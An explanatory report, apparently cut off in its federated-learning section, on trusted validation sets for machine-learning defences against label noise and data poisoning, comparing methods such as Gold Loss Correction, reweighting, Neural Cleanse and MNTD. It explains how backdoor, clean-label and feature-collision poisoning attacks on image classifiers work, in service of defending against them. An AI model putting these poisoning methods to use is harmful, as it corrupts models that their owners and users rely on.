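# Crowdsourced trusted validation sets for machine-learning defences: how they are gathered, how clean they are, and how large they must be

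## What is a trusted set, and why do defences need one?

A trusted set is a small collection of examples that the builders of a machine-learning system treat as clean, because they have checked each one or have some other reason to rely on it. The rest of their data is unchecked. Many methods for handling wrong labels, or data that someone has tampered with, take a trusted set as an input. Online platforms where people label images or text for pay are an obvious source. Whether these platforms can supply a suitable set depends on how the method uses it and which of two meanings of "clean" the method requires.

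Suppose a team wants to build an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The team scrapes 50,000 pictures from the web, takes each label from the picture's caption or file name, and can afford to check 300 of them by hand. Those 300 become the trusted set. The other 49,700 are untrusted data. Most of them are probably fine, but the team cannot tell which. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, measure the proportion of trusted data by the trusted fraction t/(t + u), where t is the number of trusted examples and u the number of untrusted ones. Here it is 300/50,000, or 0.6%.

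### What can be wrong with untrusted data

Label noise means wrong labels, whatever the cause. A husky labelled "wolf" counts whether a caption-reading script, a hurried worker or a saboteur mislabelled it. Hendrycks and colleagues name all three sources.

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data to change what a model learns. It overlaps with label noise (the saboteur's husky is both), but it also includes changes to the pictures themselves. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, reports a crude real-world case in which extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels tagged "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search. Getting at the data is often easy. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Carlini and colleagues on LAION-400M, a very large public collection of captioned web images. An attacker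 could have controlled 0.01% of it, equivalent to five pictures in the team's scrape, by buying expired web domains that the collection still pointed to.

Cinà and colleagues distinguish attacks that raise the overall error rate, attacks that make the model misclassify chosen inputs, and backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that poisoning plants in a model and that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Gu and colleagues, a classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit when a small yellow sticker is on it. To plant such a backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to some training pictures and gives them the wrong label. The trigger is the only thing in those pictures that goes with the label, so the model learns to rely on it. The model still classifies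 signs without a sticker correctly, so a good score on ordinary test pictures does not rule out a backdoor. Researchers therefore also report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacked model gives the output that the attacker chose. If the model classifies 92 of 100 stop signs with the sticker as speed limits, the rate is 92%.

A clean-label attack leaves every label correct but slightly alters the inputs. For example, an attacker might add a faint pattern to a stop-sign picture that is still labelled "stop sign". This can do harm because a neural network classifies pictures by features that it computes from the pixels, and small changes to the pixels can change those features a lot. In the "feature collision" attacks that Goldblum and colleagues describe, the attacker adjusts the stop-sign picture until its features nearly match those of a particular speed-limit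 picture that the model will receive after training. A model trained on the adjusted picture learns to treat that region of feature space as "stop sign", so it misclassifies the speed-limit picture.

### Why a defender wants a reference

A defender who has only untrusted data can still look for examples that stand out from the rest. This can work when the bad examples are few and unusual, but not when the data fit two interpretations equally well. For example, if half of the husky pictures are labelled "wolf", the defender can't tell from the data alone which half is labelled correctly, but can tell with a few dozen husky pictures whose labels have been checked.

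A method against label noise can compare the labels in the trusted set with those the untrusted source tends to give similar pictures, to estimate which classes the source confuses. A poison detector can treat the set as a sample of normal inputs and flag inputs that don't resemble it. A defender can look for a backdoor in a trained model by pasting candidate triggers onto clean pictures from the set and checking which ones change the model's prediction, then try to remove the backdoor by training the model further on clean pictures.

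Some defences work without a trusted set. Han and colleagues group the methods that filter training data by what the defender takes as given: the class labels of the whole training set, a set of verified clean examples, or nothing. They say the methods that take nothing as given tend to discard a good deal of clean data to catch the poisons.

### Two meanings of "clean"

An example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input such as a picture and y is its label. "Clean" can mean that y is the right class for x, or that x is what the camera produced, with nothing added. Either property can hold without the other, which gives four cases.

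| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input intact | An ordinary stop sign under "stop sign": clean in both senses | An ordinary stop sign under "speed limit": an honest mistake or a malicious label flip |
| Input tampered with | A faintly altered stop sign under "stop sign": a clean-label attack | A stop sign with a sticker under "speed limit": a standard backdoor poison |

A worker who is asked what each of the four pictures shows will correctly answer "stop sign" every time. That answer exposes both examples in the right-hand column, but it cannot separate the two on the left. Han and colleagues write one common form of clean-label poison as x_p = x_b + δ with y_p = y_b. Here x_b is the original picture with label y_b, δ is the attacker's change, and no entry of δ is larger than a small bound ε. The change does not alter the correct label, so an honest worker gives the same answer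 before and after it. The answer is therefore evidence about y but not about δ. Agreement among more workers makes the label more certain but still provides no evidence about δ. Han and colleagues use the term "integrity judgment" for the separate verdict on whether anybody has tampered with the example.

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to find clean examples inside poisoned data, sorts attacks the same way, by whether the attacker changes the label only, the input only, or both. The kind of attack affects what an inspector can see. A flipped label contradicts the picture beside it. So does the label on a standard backdoor poison, and the inspector may catch the contradiction without considering the sticker. When an attack changes only the input, the label still matches the picture, and the professional inspectors recruited for the study missed over 86% of such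 poisons, compared with roughly a tenth of the others. Much of the literature uses a coarser division into dirty-label attacks, which change labels, and clean-label attacks, which do not. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), another survey, pairs dirty-label attacks with label audits, and clean-label attacks with either an examination of the model's internal features or a training procedure that resists poison.

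Input-only attacks can still be visible. Goldblum and colleagues point out that many published clean-label attacks allow changes so large that the images look corrupted, and Han and colleagues also include in this category poisons in which a small patch covers part of a correctly labelled image. A worker may well notice an odd patch but won't report it if asked only to name the object, so the wording of the task matters as well as the worker's eyesight. Zeng and colleagues asked their inspectors both whether the image was clean and whether it matched its label.

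Which meaning matters depends on the defence. A method that estimates how often huskies are labelled "wolf" mainly needs correct labels. A detector that uses the trusted set to define normal inputs also needs examples without the attacker's changes. If the set includes a stop sign with the attacker's sticker, even correctly labelled, the detector will treat the sticker as normal. The same example could be harmless, or even useful, to a method that repairs a backdoored model. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defence described by Goldblum and colleagues, adds a reconstructed trigger to clean pictures and trains the model on them with correct labels, so that it unlearns the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

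The contamination of a trusted set is the share of its examples that are mislabelled or poisoned. If three of the team's 300 examples are bad, contamination is 1%. Suppose the team skipped the check and drew 300 pictures at random. If 5% of the scrape is poisoned, the set will contain about 15 poisoned pictures. If only five pictures in the whole scrape are poisoned, the chance that the set contains any of them is about 3%. An unchecked sample may be clean by luck, but the defender does not know the poisoning rate and so cannot tell how likely that is.

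### Where a trusted set can come from

The team may already have a trusted set. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that trusted examples usually exist, because people already gather them for validation and test sets, the held-out examples used to measure a model. That argument is about labels, and even careful relabelling leaves any tampering in place if the held-out pictures come from the same scrape as the training data. A team that takes its own photographs, and keeps them where nobody else can alter them, gets both correct labels and untampered pictures. But Hendrycks and colleagues also assume that the trusted examples come from the same distribution as the correctly labelled data in general, and 300 pictures of signs near the office may look little like 50,000 from the web.

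Experts can judge examples that laypeople cannot. A radiologist can label medical scans, and Han and colleagues have in mind a forensic specialist who checks each example for tampering. This work is slow, and its cost grows in proportion to the number of examples. An examiner thorough enough to certify clean examples will also confirm that some are poisoned. Han and colleagues propose keeping these, labelled as poisoned, because they show which part of the data the attacker is tampering with.

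Crowdsourcing has been described as a source of both poisoned and trusted data. Zeng and colleagues mention crowdsourcing platforms among the external data sources that expose a model to poisoning, while Han and colleagues list crowdsourced inspection among the ways to obtain verified examples. The two views are compatible if the controls differ, but someone has to supply those controls. This dependence is explicit in *A Data Prism* (2017), a theoretical paper that models a crowd in which a fraction α of the workers is reliable. Each reliable worker gets any given answer wrong independently and with limited probability. The remaining 1 − α may answer in any way at all, including whatever would mislead the learner most. The learner also receives a few verified answers, which have to come from outside the crowd because the crowd supplies the untrusted data.

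Even when a vendor is trusted, a set bought from them is only about as reliable as the buyer's knowledge of how the vendor gathered and stored it. Zeng and colleagues grant that a defender who can collect data from trusted sources can easily meet the assumption of a clean set, but their examples of untrusted data include data purchased from vendors.

Software can also pick the trusted set out of the untrusted data. Zeng and colleagues propose one such method, and *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) also splits a clean subset from a poisoned dataset for existing defences to use. This is easier than cleaning the whole dataset, because the program can miss most of the clean examples as long as nearly all of those it selects are clean. It still has to rely on assumptions. Zeng and colleagues assume that poisoning shifts data away from the clean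 distribution and that the poisoned examples are in the minority.

### How the assumption became standard

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) gave an early theoretical statement of the idea in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. They proposed a "semi-verified" model, in which a learner has a large untrusted dataset and a small, carefully checked one. The model is based on semi-supervised learning, where a learner has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and it raises a similar question about whether plentiful untrusted data can reduce the amount of trusted data a task requires. They observe that it can't without some assumption about the untrusted data, at least some of which must be honest.

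Many early methods for handling label noise treated every label as suspect. Hendrycks and colleagues (2018) instead assumed that some labels could be trusted, as a few others had before them. Veit and colleagues, for example, had used human-verified labels to train a network that cleans the rest. Work on backdoors relied on clean data almost from the start. In *SoK*, a review of 183 backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) date the first countermeasures to 2018. One of these, Fine-Pruning, runs clean inputs through a model to find the neurons that stay idle. Abad and colleagues assume that the defender has a clean set that was not used in training, whatever else the defender lacks, and call this a standard assumption. Terms for trusted data vary, and include "base set" (Zeng and colleagues), "clean validation set" (Cinà and colleagues) and "gold standard" labels (Hendrycks and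 colleagues). NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, has published an official taxonomy of the attacks, with a glossary.

Researchers only later discussed whether defenders can get such a set. Zeng and colleagues complained in 2022 that many defences assumed they could, and that hardly anyone had examined whether this was valid. Han and colleagues object more to the assumption that the set is clean than to its assumed size, which ranges from 100 examples to a fifth of the training data. They argue that sets of that size are likely to contain some contamination.

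## How does a small trusted set correct training on noisy labels?

Label noise is the easiest case to start with because the trusted set needs only correct labels. A large neural network will fit noisy labels. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments in which a standard image network fitted any proportion of flipped training labels and then did poorly on new pictures. Training on the trusted set alone avoids the bad labels, but a network learns little from a small set. When Ren and colleagues trained a network on only 1,000 clean images in ten classes, it classified 46.6% of the test pictures correctly. The same network reached 68.0% after training on the full dataset with 40% of the labels wrong. The noisy data are therefore worth keeping if a few checked labels can limit the harm from the wrong ones.

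### Gold Loss Correction, step by step

Hendrycks and colleagues use the trusted set to estimate how often examples of each true class are given each label, and then account for those rates when training a model. They call the method Gold Loss Correction (GLC), after the "gold standard" labels in the trusted set.

The rates form a matrix C with one row and one column per class. The entry C_ij = p(ỹ = j | y = i) is the probability that an example whose true class y is i carries the label ỹ = j in the untrusted data. If a scrape contains only huskies and wolves, and 30% of the huskies are labelled "wolf" while 10% of the wolves are labelled "husky", the husky row of C is (0.7, 0.3) and the wolf row is (0.1, 0.9). The team that owns the scrape doesn't know these rates and has to estimate them.

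First, the team trains an ordinary classifier on the untrusted data. The classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw scores into one probability per class. Because the classifier has learned from noisy labels, these probabilities approximate p(ỹ | x), the chance that the noisy source would label picture x "husky" or "wolf". For a typical husky, they should be near (0.7, 0.3).

Next, the team runs this classifier on the trusted pictures and averages its output within each true class. If three trusted huskies get (0.75, 0.25), (0.62, 0.38) and (0.73, 0.27), the estimated husky row is their average, (0.70, 0.30). In symbols, with A_i for the trusted examples of class i,

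Ĉ_ij = (1/|A_i|) Σ p̂(ỹ = j | x), summed over the x in A_i.

Counting the classifier's top guesses, as in an ordinary confusion matrix, would be simpler but would hide the noise completely here. The top guess for all three huskies is "husky", so the count gives (1, 0). Hendrycks and colleagues saw this bias when they inspected the matrices, and training with confusion matrices instead roughly doubled their models' errors on one standard image dataset.

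Finally, the team trains a new model from scratch. Its output s is meant to be the probability of each true class, but the labels available for training are noisy, so the method converts s into a prediction about noisy labels before comparing the two. The conversion is s̃ = Ĉᵀs, where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of the matrix. If the model gives a picture s = (0.8, 0.2), then

- the probability of the label "husky" is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58
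- the probability of the label "wolf" is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the picture's label, after the conversion. If a husky is labelled "wolf", the loss is −ln 0.42 ≈ 0.87. Without the conversion it would be −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61, so the correction weakens the push towards the wrong answer. The correction also changes which prediction fits the noisy labels best. Husky pictures are labelled "husky" 70% of the time and "wolf" 30% of the time, and the only s for which Ĉᵀs equals (0.7, 0.3) is (1, 0). The best fit therefore gives "husky" a probability of 1 for these pictures. The method skips the conversion for trusted pictures.

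### What the correction assumes

The averaging step assumes that p(ỹ | y, x) = p(ỹ | x), meaning that once the picture x is known, the true class y does not help predict the noisy label ỹ. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this conditional-independence assumption reasonable because whatever assigns the noisy labels seldom has access to the true ones. They also prove that it holds whenever each picture has only one possible true class.

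Training through the matrix needs the stricter condition that the noise depends only on the class (p(ỹ | y, x) = p(ỹ | y)). Suppose that half of the huskies stand in snow, and the labelling script calls 50% of those wolves but only 10% of the others. The class average is still 30% and the husky row is still (0.7, 0.3), but that row is wrong for every husky. The correction is too weak for the snowy pictures and too strong for the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that training on the trusted pictures without the conversion makes up for some of this.

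C must also be invertible, so that different probabilities for the true class give different probabilities for the label. If half of each class carried the other's label, both rows would be (0.5, 0.5), so every s would give the same result and no trusted set could make those labels useful. If instead every husky were labelled "wolf" and every wolf "husky", all the labels would be wrong, but anyone who knew of the swap could recover the true classes from them.

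### How much the correction gains

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GLC on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They kept the correct labels on a random part of the training pictures as the trusted set and corrupted the labels on the rest. Noise of strength m replaces each label with probability m. "Uniform" noise draws the new label at random from all the classes, while "flip" noise changes the label to one particular wrong class.

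Hendrycks and colleagues repeated each test at eleven noise strengths from 0 to 1 and report the area under the curve of test error against strength. Because the strengths span an interval of length 1, this area is roughly the average error across them. A value of 6.6 therefore means an average error of about 6.6%, not the error at any particular noise level. The average includes extreme settings in which flip noise leaves no label correct. The instructions published with the code start the calculation at strength 0.1, so the reported figures may not include the noise-free case.

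A trusted fraction of 5% on CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, or about 250 per class. The paper's formula divides trusted examples by untrusted ones (t/u), which would give 2,381 images, but the difference hardly matters here. In the table, "no correction" means ordinary training on all the data, and Forward is an earlier method by Patrini and colleagues that estimates C without trusted data.

| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Trusted images | Trained on trusted images alone | No correction | Forward | GLC |
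|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2,500 (5%) | 39.6 | 31.9 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| Uniform | 5,000 (10%) | 31.3 | 31.9 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| Uniform | 12,500 (25%) | 17.4 | 32.7 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| Flip | 2,500 (5%) | 39.6 | 53.3 | 38.6 | 6.6 |
| Flip | 5,000 (10%) | 31.3 | 53.2 | 36.5 | 6.2 |
| Flip | 12,500 (25%) | 17.4 | 52.7 | 37.6 | 6.1 |

GLC beats both simple alternatives by a wide margin in every row. The comparison with Forward is more informative about the trusted set. Under uniform noise with 2,500 trusted images the two methods tie, so the checked labels added almost nothing. Under flip noise Forward makes about six times as many errors as GLC. Forward estimates each row of C from a picture that the noisy classifier assigns to a class with high confidence, on the assumption that the picture belongs to that class. This works as long as the correct label is the most common one. Once more than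 half of the huskies are labelled "wolf", the classifier assigns huskies to "wolf" with high confidence, and the error can be detected only with outside information.

Flip noise is also why extra trusted images help so little. Using five times as many lowers the error only from 6.6 to 6.1, because 250 per class already give a good estimate of C. The error falls further under uniform noise, from 9.0 to 6.4, probably in part because the range of noise strengths ends at 1, where uniform labels carry no information and the model can learn only from the trusted images.

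The paper's results for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, are best left aside because the results table probably lists the wrong trusted fractions. At a trusted fraction of 5%, which would be at least 2,500 digits, the table gives an error of 37.6% for a network trained on the trusted digits alone, which is implausibly high for so easy a task. The published error curve for MNIST is also headed "1% trusted", a fraction missing from the table. The same mismatch affects SST, a set of short film reviews.

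CIFAR-100 divides the same number of training images among 100 classes, so a 5% trusted set has only about 25 per class. Under flip noise, the error is 27.1% with GLC, 62.1% with no correction and 82.4% when training on the trusted images alone. GLC helps much less under uniform noise, where the error is 42.4%, compared with 48.8% with no correction. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested how much errors in the estimate of C affected the results by substituting the true matrix in the 5% flip-noise test. This lowered the error by less than one percentage point, so for flip noise, estimating C from about 25 images per class worked nearly as well as knowing it exactly.

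All of this noise follows a matrix the researchers chose, which suits a method that estimates one. In a less favourable test, they took the noisy labels from a poorly trained classifier that was right about 40% of the time on CIFAR-10. Its mistakes depended on the individual picture as well as the class, which satisfies the assumption behind the averaging step but not the stricter one. With 500 trusted images (1%), GLC reached an error of 26.9%, against 28.3% with no correction; with 2,500, it reached 21.9% against 27.1%. These gains are much smaller than those in the table, but they are probably a better guide to performance on labels scraped from web pages.

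Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures from online shops with labels taken from the surrounding text, has naturally occurring label noise. With all 50,000 human-labelled pictures as the trusted set, GLC classified 80.7% of the test pictures correctly, against 79.0% for Forward under the same training procedure. At that size, the human-labelled pictures are useful for training directly, and a better estimate of C adds less. GLC's lead over distillation, which first trains a network on the trusted data alone, shrank as the number of trusted pictures grew.

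### Weighting examples one by one

Ren and colleagues reweight training examples instead of modelling the noise. Their method recalculates each example's weight throughout training, so that examples whose labels seem harmful count for little or nothing.

Networks learn in small steps. At each step the program takes a batch of examples, 100 in these experiments, and computes the gradient of the loss for each of them. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter of the network, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Ordinary training moves the parameters a little way against the average gradient. Ren and colleagues insert a trial before each such move:

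1. Write down the step that the network would take if each example i had a weight ε_i.
2. Compute the loss of the resulting network on a batch from the trusted set.
3. Differentiate that loss with respect to each ε_i, starting from weights of zero. The result is the effect on the trusted loss of giving example i slightly more influence.
4. Set the weight to zero if more influence would raise the trusted loss. Otherwise make it proportional to the reduction.
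5. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1, and take the real step with them.

Up to a constant, the derivative is minus the dot product of example i's gradient and the average gradient over the trusted batch. An example therefore gets weight to the extent that it moves the network's parameters in the same direction as the trusted examples do.

Suppose a network has only two parameters and the average trusted gradient is (1, −2). Three training examples with gradients (2, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 0) then have dot products of 4, −3 and 1 with the trusted gradient. The negative product is set to zero, and the other two are scaled to sum to 1, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A husky mislabelled "wolf" would typically be like the second example, because it pulls the network towards calling huskies wolves while the trusted huskies pull it the other way. Training with this reweighting takes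 about three times as long as ordinary training.

With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 trusted images, the method reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for ordinary training. However, Ren and colleagues also tested random weights as a control, and these reached 86.1% without any trusted data. Random weights keep the network from fitting any one example closely, which seems to be nearly enough when errors are spread evenly over the classes.

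The random-weight control fails when the wrong labels all fall in one class. A second test moved 40% of the labels to a single "background" class, as happens when annotators overlook an object and leave the picture in the default category. Random weights reached only 69.5%, while reweighting reached 86.7% with ten trusted images per class. A simpler method, which stopped ordinary training early and then trained further on the same 100 trusted images, came close at 85.2%. Reweighting's lead over this method was wider on CIFAR-100, at 59.3% against 55.2%.

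Ren and colleagues also varied the size of the trusted set, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped to one class. With only 15 trusted images across all ten classes, accuracy was about two points lower than with larger sets, and it stopped improving beyond about 100 images. Models trained further on the trusted images did much worse with 15 of them and caught up only at around 1,000. The researchers conclude that the trusted set "acts more like a regularizer rather than a data source". A regulariser is anything that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. The network still learns what dogs and trucks look like from the noisy images. The trusted images only have to indicate the direction in which to correct the training, and one or two per class may be enough for that.

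Hendrycks and colleagues compared reweighting with their own method, GLC, and found that reweighting did far worse. On CIFAR-10 with 2,500 trusted images, its average error was 30.5% under uniform noise and 21.9% under flip noise, against 9.0% and 6.6% for GLC. Part of the gap arises because reweighting can ignore a bad label but cannot reinterpret it, which leaves it little to learn from when most labels are wrong, as they are at half of the noise strengths averaged. That does not explain CIFAR-100, where reweighting did worse than no correction at every size of trusted set. Researchers who run a competitor's method may not tune it as its inventors would, so these figures are weaker evidence about reweighting than Ren and colleagues' own tests at 40% noise.

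### Learning a rule for the weights

The weights in Ren and colleagues' method last for a single step. Meta-Weight-Net, which Shu and colleagues published in 2019, instead learns a weighting rule that carries over from step to step. The rule is a small second network that takes an example's current loss and returns a weight between 0 and 1. In each round of training, the classifier first takes a trial step with weights from this network. The program then measures the classifier's loss on the trusted set and uses the gradient of that loss to adjust the small network. Finally, the classifier takes its real step with the adjusted weights.

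Mislabelled examples tend to have a high loss, which is a reason to give high-loss examples less weight. But Ren and colleagues point out that examples from rare classes also tend to have a high loss, and that methods for unbalanced data give them more weight for that reason. No fixed rule is obviously right for a dataset with both problems, so Meta-Weight-Net uses the trusted set to learn whether the weight should rise or fall with the loss. Every example's weight comes from the same curve, so an error in the trusted set that changes the curve affects the weighting of all the training data.

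### Where these methods stand in 2025 and 2026

Later work has moved further towards rules with few parameters. *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) uses three. It compares the probability the classifier gives to an example's label with the highest probability it gives to any class. An example is easy if the classifier confidently predicts its label, hard if it confidently predicts another class, and moderate otherwise. Each parameter controls the weight of one of these categories. After every training batch, the method adjusts the parameters with one gradient step on a batch of held-out examples, whose labels need not be clean.

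Moturu and colleagues tested LiLAW on CIFAR-100 with half of the labels wrong, varying the held-out set from 5% to 30% of the size of the training set. LiLAW improved accuracy by 0.9 to 1.6 points, from about 75%, and the gain showed no trend with the size of the held-out set. Bad labels in the held-out set also made little difference. In a test with 20% training noise, the gain was 0.67 points with a clean held-out set and 0.59 points when 90% of the held-out labels were noisy.

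The mathematics of LiLAW suggests that its held-out set can be small or dirty without much consequence, because the labels have little influence. Moturu and colleagues show that the gradients for the "easy" and "hard" numbers each keep the same sign throughout training, so the first number falls and the second rises whatever the held-out labels are. The labels affect only how fast this happens. GLC depends far more on its trusted set, so LiLAW's results do not show that GLC could work with a smaller or dirtier one, or that trusted sets are unnecessary in general.

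LiLAW's theoretical guarantee also covers only milder noise. Examples of each class must carry their correct label more often than any one wrong label, and each label must be given to more examples of the class it names than of any other class. Moturu and colleagues acknowledge that two or three classes of Clothing1M don't meet these conditions. On that dataset, LiLAW reached 71.4%, compared with 69.2% for ordinary training. GLC reached 80.7%, but it used a different network and trained on 50,000 human-labelled pictures, so the gap between GLC and LiLAW is suggestive at most.

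Pretraining has probably made more practical difference than any weighting scheme. The networks in LiLAW's main tests were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On CIFAR-100 with half of the labels wrong, training all of a network's parameters gave an average accuracy of 46.3% over five runs. Training only the last two layers, which leaves much less room to memorise bad labels, gave 74.7%, and LiLAW raised that to 76.2%. The two 2018 methods made most of their large gains on networks trained from scratch, and they may add less to a network that starts with good features and can't easily overfit. LiLAW had more room to improve accuracy on medical images, which look little like those in ImageNet. At 50% noise, its gains there ranged from 0.4 points on images of blood cells to 20 points on images of tissue.

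The evidence on how large the trusted set must be is older and thinner for text. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GLC on IMDB, a set of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. With 5% of the 25,000 training reviews as the trusted set, the error under flip noise was 25.2, against 49.2 with no correction. The model was a small network that learned its vocabulary from scratch, so the result is a poor guide to a modern language model. GLC also needs a fixed list of classes, since C has a row for each. It could apply to a language model that sorts reviews or flags abusive posts, but not to one that writes free text. Reweighting requires only a loss and its gradients, so in principle it has no such limit, but it triples the computation needed for training, which is a serious drawback for a large model.

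### What decides how many trusted examples are enough

The trusted sets in these experiments range from 15 to 50,000 images, mostly because the methods have to estimate different things. A method that needs only a direction for the next training step can use a handful of examples. GLC has to estimate every entry of C, which has K(K − 1) independent entries for K classes. That is two for huskies and wolves, 90 for CIFAR-10 and 9,900 for CIFAR-100.

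Since each row of C is an average over the trusted examples of one class, the number per class matters more than the total. If the true rate at which huskies carry the label "wolf" is 30%, and the noisy classifier's probabilities are right on average, the standard error of the estimate from n trusted huskies is at most √(0.3 × 0.7/n). With 300 trusted pictures split evenly among ten classes, each class has 30, and the error is at most about 8 percentage points. With 100 classes, each has three, and the error could be as large as 26 points, which makes the row nearly useless. More trusted pictures reduce this sampling error but do not correct errors in the noisy classifier's probabilities.

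The severity of the noise affects how much harm an error in C does. With the rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.9), the two classes receive the label "husky" at rates that differ by 0.6. If the estimates of both rates are 0.03 too high, the model's predicted probability for a picture shifts by 0.03/0.6, or 0.05. Heavier noise might give the rows (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), where the rates differ by only 0.1, and the same error would shift the probability by 0.3. To reduce the shift to 0.05 again, the team would need estimates six times as precise, and therefore about 36 times as many trusted examples. Noise is severe in this sense when it makes the classes hard to tell apart by their labels. The share of wrong labels is an imperfect measure of this, because a complete swap of two classes makes all their labels wrong but leaves the rates as far apart as they can be.

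On CIFAR-100, the benefit of a larger trusted set depended on the structure of the noise. Raising the set from about 25 to about 125 images per class lowered GLC's error by 2.4 points under flip noise, from 27.1% to 24.7%. The error fell by 9.4 points when labels were scattered among a few similar classes, and by 15.1 points when they were scattered among all 100. Flip noise puts only two non-zero entries in each row of the corruption matrix, and a few examples are enough to find them. GLC also trains on the trusted images, so the improvements reflect the extra training data as well as better estimates of the matrix.

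The trusted set needs examples of every class, a requirement that is easy to overlook. If a class makes up 1% of the scrape, 300 pictures drawn at random contain three examples of it on average, and there is a 5% chance that they contain none. With none, GLC has nothing to average for that class's row of the corruption matrix. Reweighting still runs, but it gives weight to the missing class's examples only when their gradients happen to agree with those of trusted pictures from other classes. A team can reduce the risk by drawing equal numbers of pictures to check from each noisy label. Because those labels are unreliable, the team has to count the classes again after the check and draw more pictures if the rare class falls short.

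## How do defences against poisoning use a trusted set, and how large must it be?

A poisoned example can carry a correct label, so most defences against poisoning need a trusted set with untampered inputs as well as correct labels. Researchers usually assume that the defender has between 100 and a few thousand such examples. Whether that is enough depends on the attack and on how the defender uses the examples. The defender may use them to recognise poisoned data, to test or repair a trained model, or to decide which contributors to trust.

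### Detecting poisoned examples

A trigger that a person would overlook may stand out when a program describes the picture by its frequencies instead of its pixels. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), the same tool that JPEG compression relies on. The DCT rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad and gradual to very fine. For a row of N pixels with brightness I(x), the weight of the pattern with frequency u is

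F(u) = c_u Σ I(x) cos[π(2x + 1)u / 2N], summed over the pixels x = 0, …, N − 1,

where c_u is a scaling constant. For a whole picture, the program applies the formula along the rows and then down the columns.

Natural pictures have most of their energy in the low frequencies because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A smooth row of four pixels with brightness 10, 12, 14 and 16 has the weights 26, −4.5, 0 and −0.3, from lowest to highest frequency. If a trigger raises the third pixel by 40, the weights become 46, −15.3, −20 and 25.8. The highest-frequency weight is no longer close to zero because only fine patterns can reproduce such a sharp jump.

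The defender has no known poisoned pictures on which to train a detector, so it makes both kinds of training example from the trusted pictures. It copies them, adds random patches, noise and other stand-ins for a trigger to the copies, and trains a small network to distinguish the originals from the altered copies by their frequencies. The network then screens the untrusted pictures. Each trusted picture can yield many altered copies, which helps to explain how a detector can work with 100 trusted pictures. The method works only if the real trigger leaves traces similar to those of the stand-ins, and a trigger made of soft, gradual changes leaves fewer such traces.

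### Detecting a backdoored model

A team that downloads a trained model may never see the data behind it. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which Xu and colleagues published in 2021, therefore tests the model itself:

1. Train many small models on the trusted set, and plant a randomly chosen backdoor in some of them.
2. Give every model the same list of query inputs and record the outputs.
3. Train a classifier to tell from these outputs whether a model has a backdoor.
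4. Give the queries to the suspect model and pass its outputs to the classifier.

MNTD trains its small models on the trusted examples, so there must be enough of them for the models to learn the task at least roughly. A network that Ren and colleagues trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures classified fewer than half of the test pictures correctly. The small models don't have to be accurate, though, as long as they react to backdoors in the way a full-sized model would. MNTD only flags backdoored models, so a team whose model is flagged still has to repair it or find another.

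### Removing a backdoor

Neural Cleanse looks for the trigger before it repairs the model. For each class t, it searches for a patch that makes the model assign the trusted pictures to t. The patch has a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 to 1. The program chooses them to minimise

Σ ℓ(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ|m|, summed over the trusted pictures x.

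The first term is the loss of the model f on the patched picture, with t as the target label. The second term penalises large masks, and λ sets how heavily. The result is roughly the smallest patch that makes f output t on most of the pictures.

Suppose a model has a backdoor that makes it label any sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit. The search might find that, because of the backdoor, a patch of 15 pixels is enough to make the model answer "speed limit", while every other class needs a patch of about 100. The class with the unusually small patch is the suspected target. The defender then adds that patch to trusted pictures and trains the model to label them correctly.

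The trusted pictures matter in both steps. If the defender has only a handful, the search may find a patch that works on those pictures and few others, and the repair will then train the model to ignore the wrong patch.

I-BAU, a later method, drops the search for a target class. It solves

min over θ, max over δ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i), with δ no larger than a set bound,

where θ stands for the model's parameters and (x_i, y_i) are the n trusted examples. The inner step finds the one small change δ that does the most damage when added to all the trusted pictures. The outer step adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the right labels in spite of it, and the two steps alternate. The "I" stands for "implicit", after the way the method calculates the outer step: it takes into account that the most damaging δ shifts as the parameters do. A backdoor trigger is a change of this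 kind, so training against the worst δ should weaken the trigger even if the two do not match exactly.

### Weighting contributors in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. A server sends the current model to the clients, each client trains it on its own data and returns an update (a list of changes to the parameters), and the server combines the updates. Google has used this to train next-word prediction on phone keyboards. The server can't check the training examples because it never sees them, and a malicious client can send any update.

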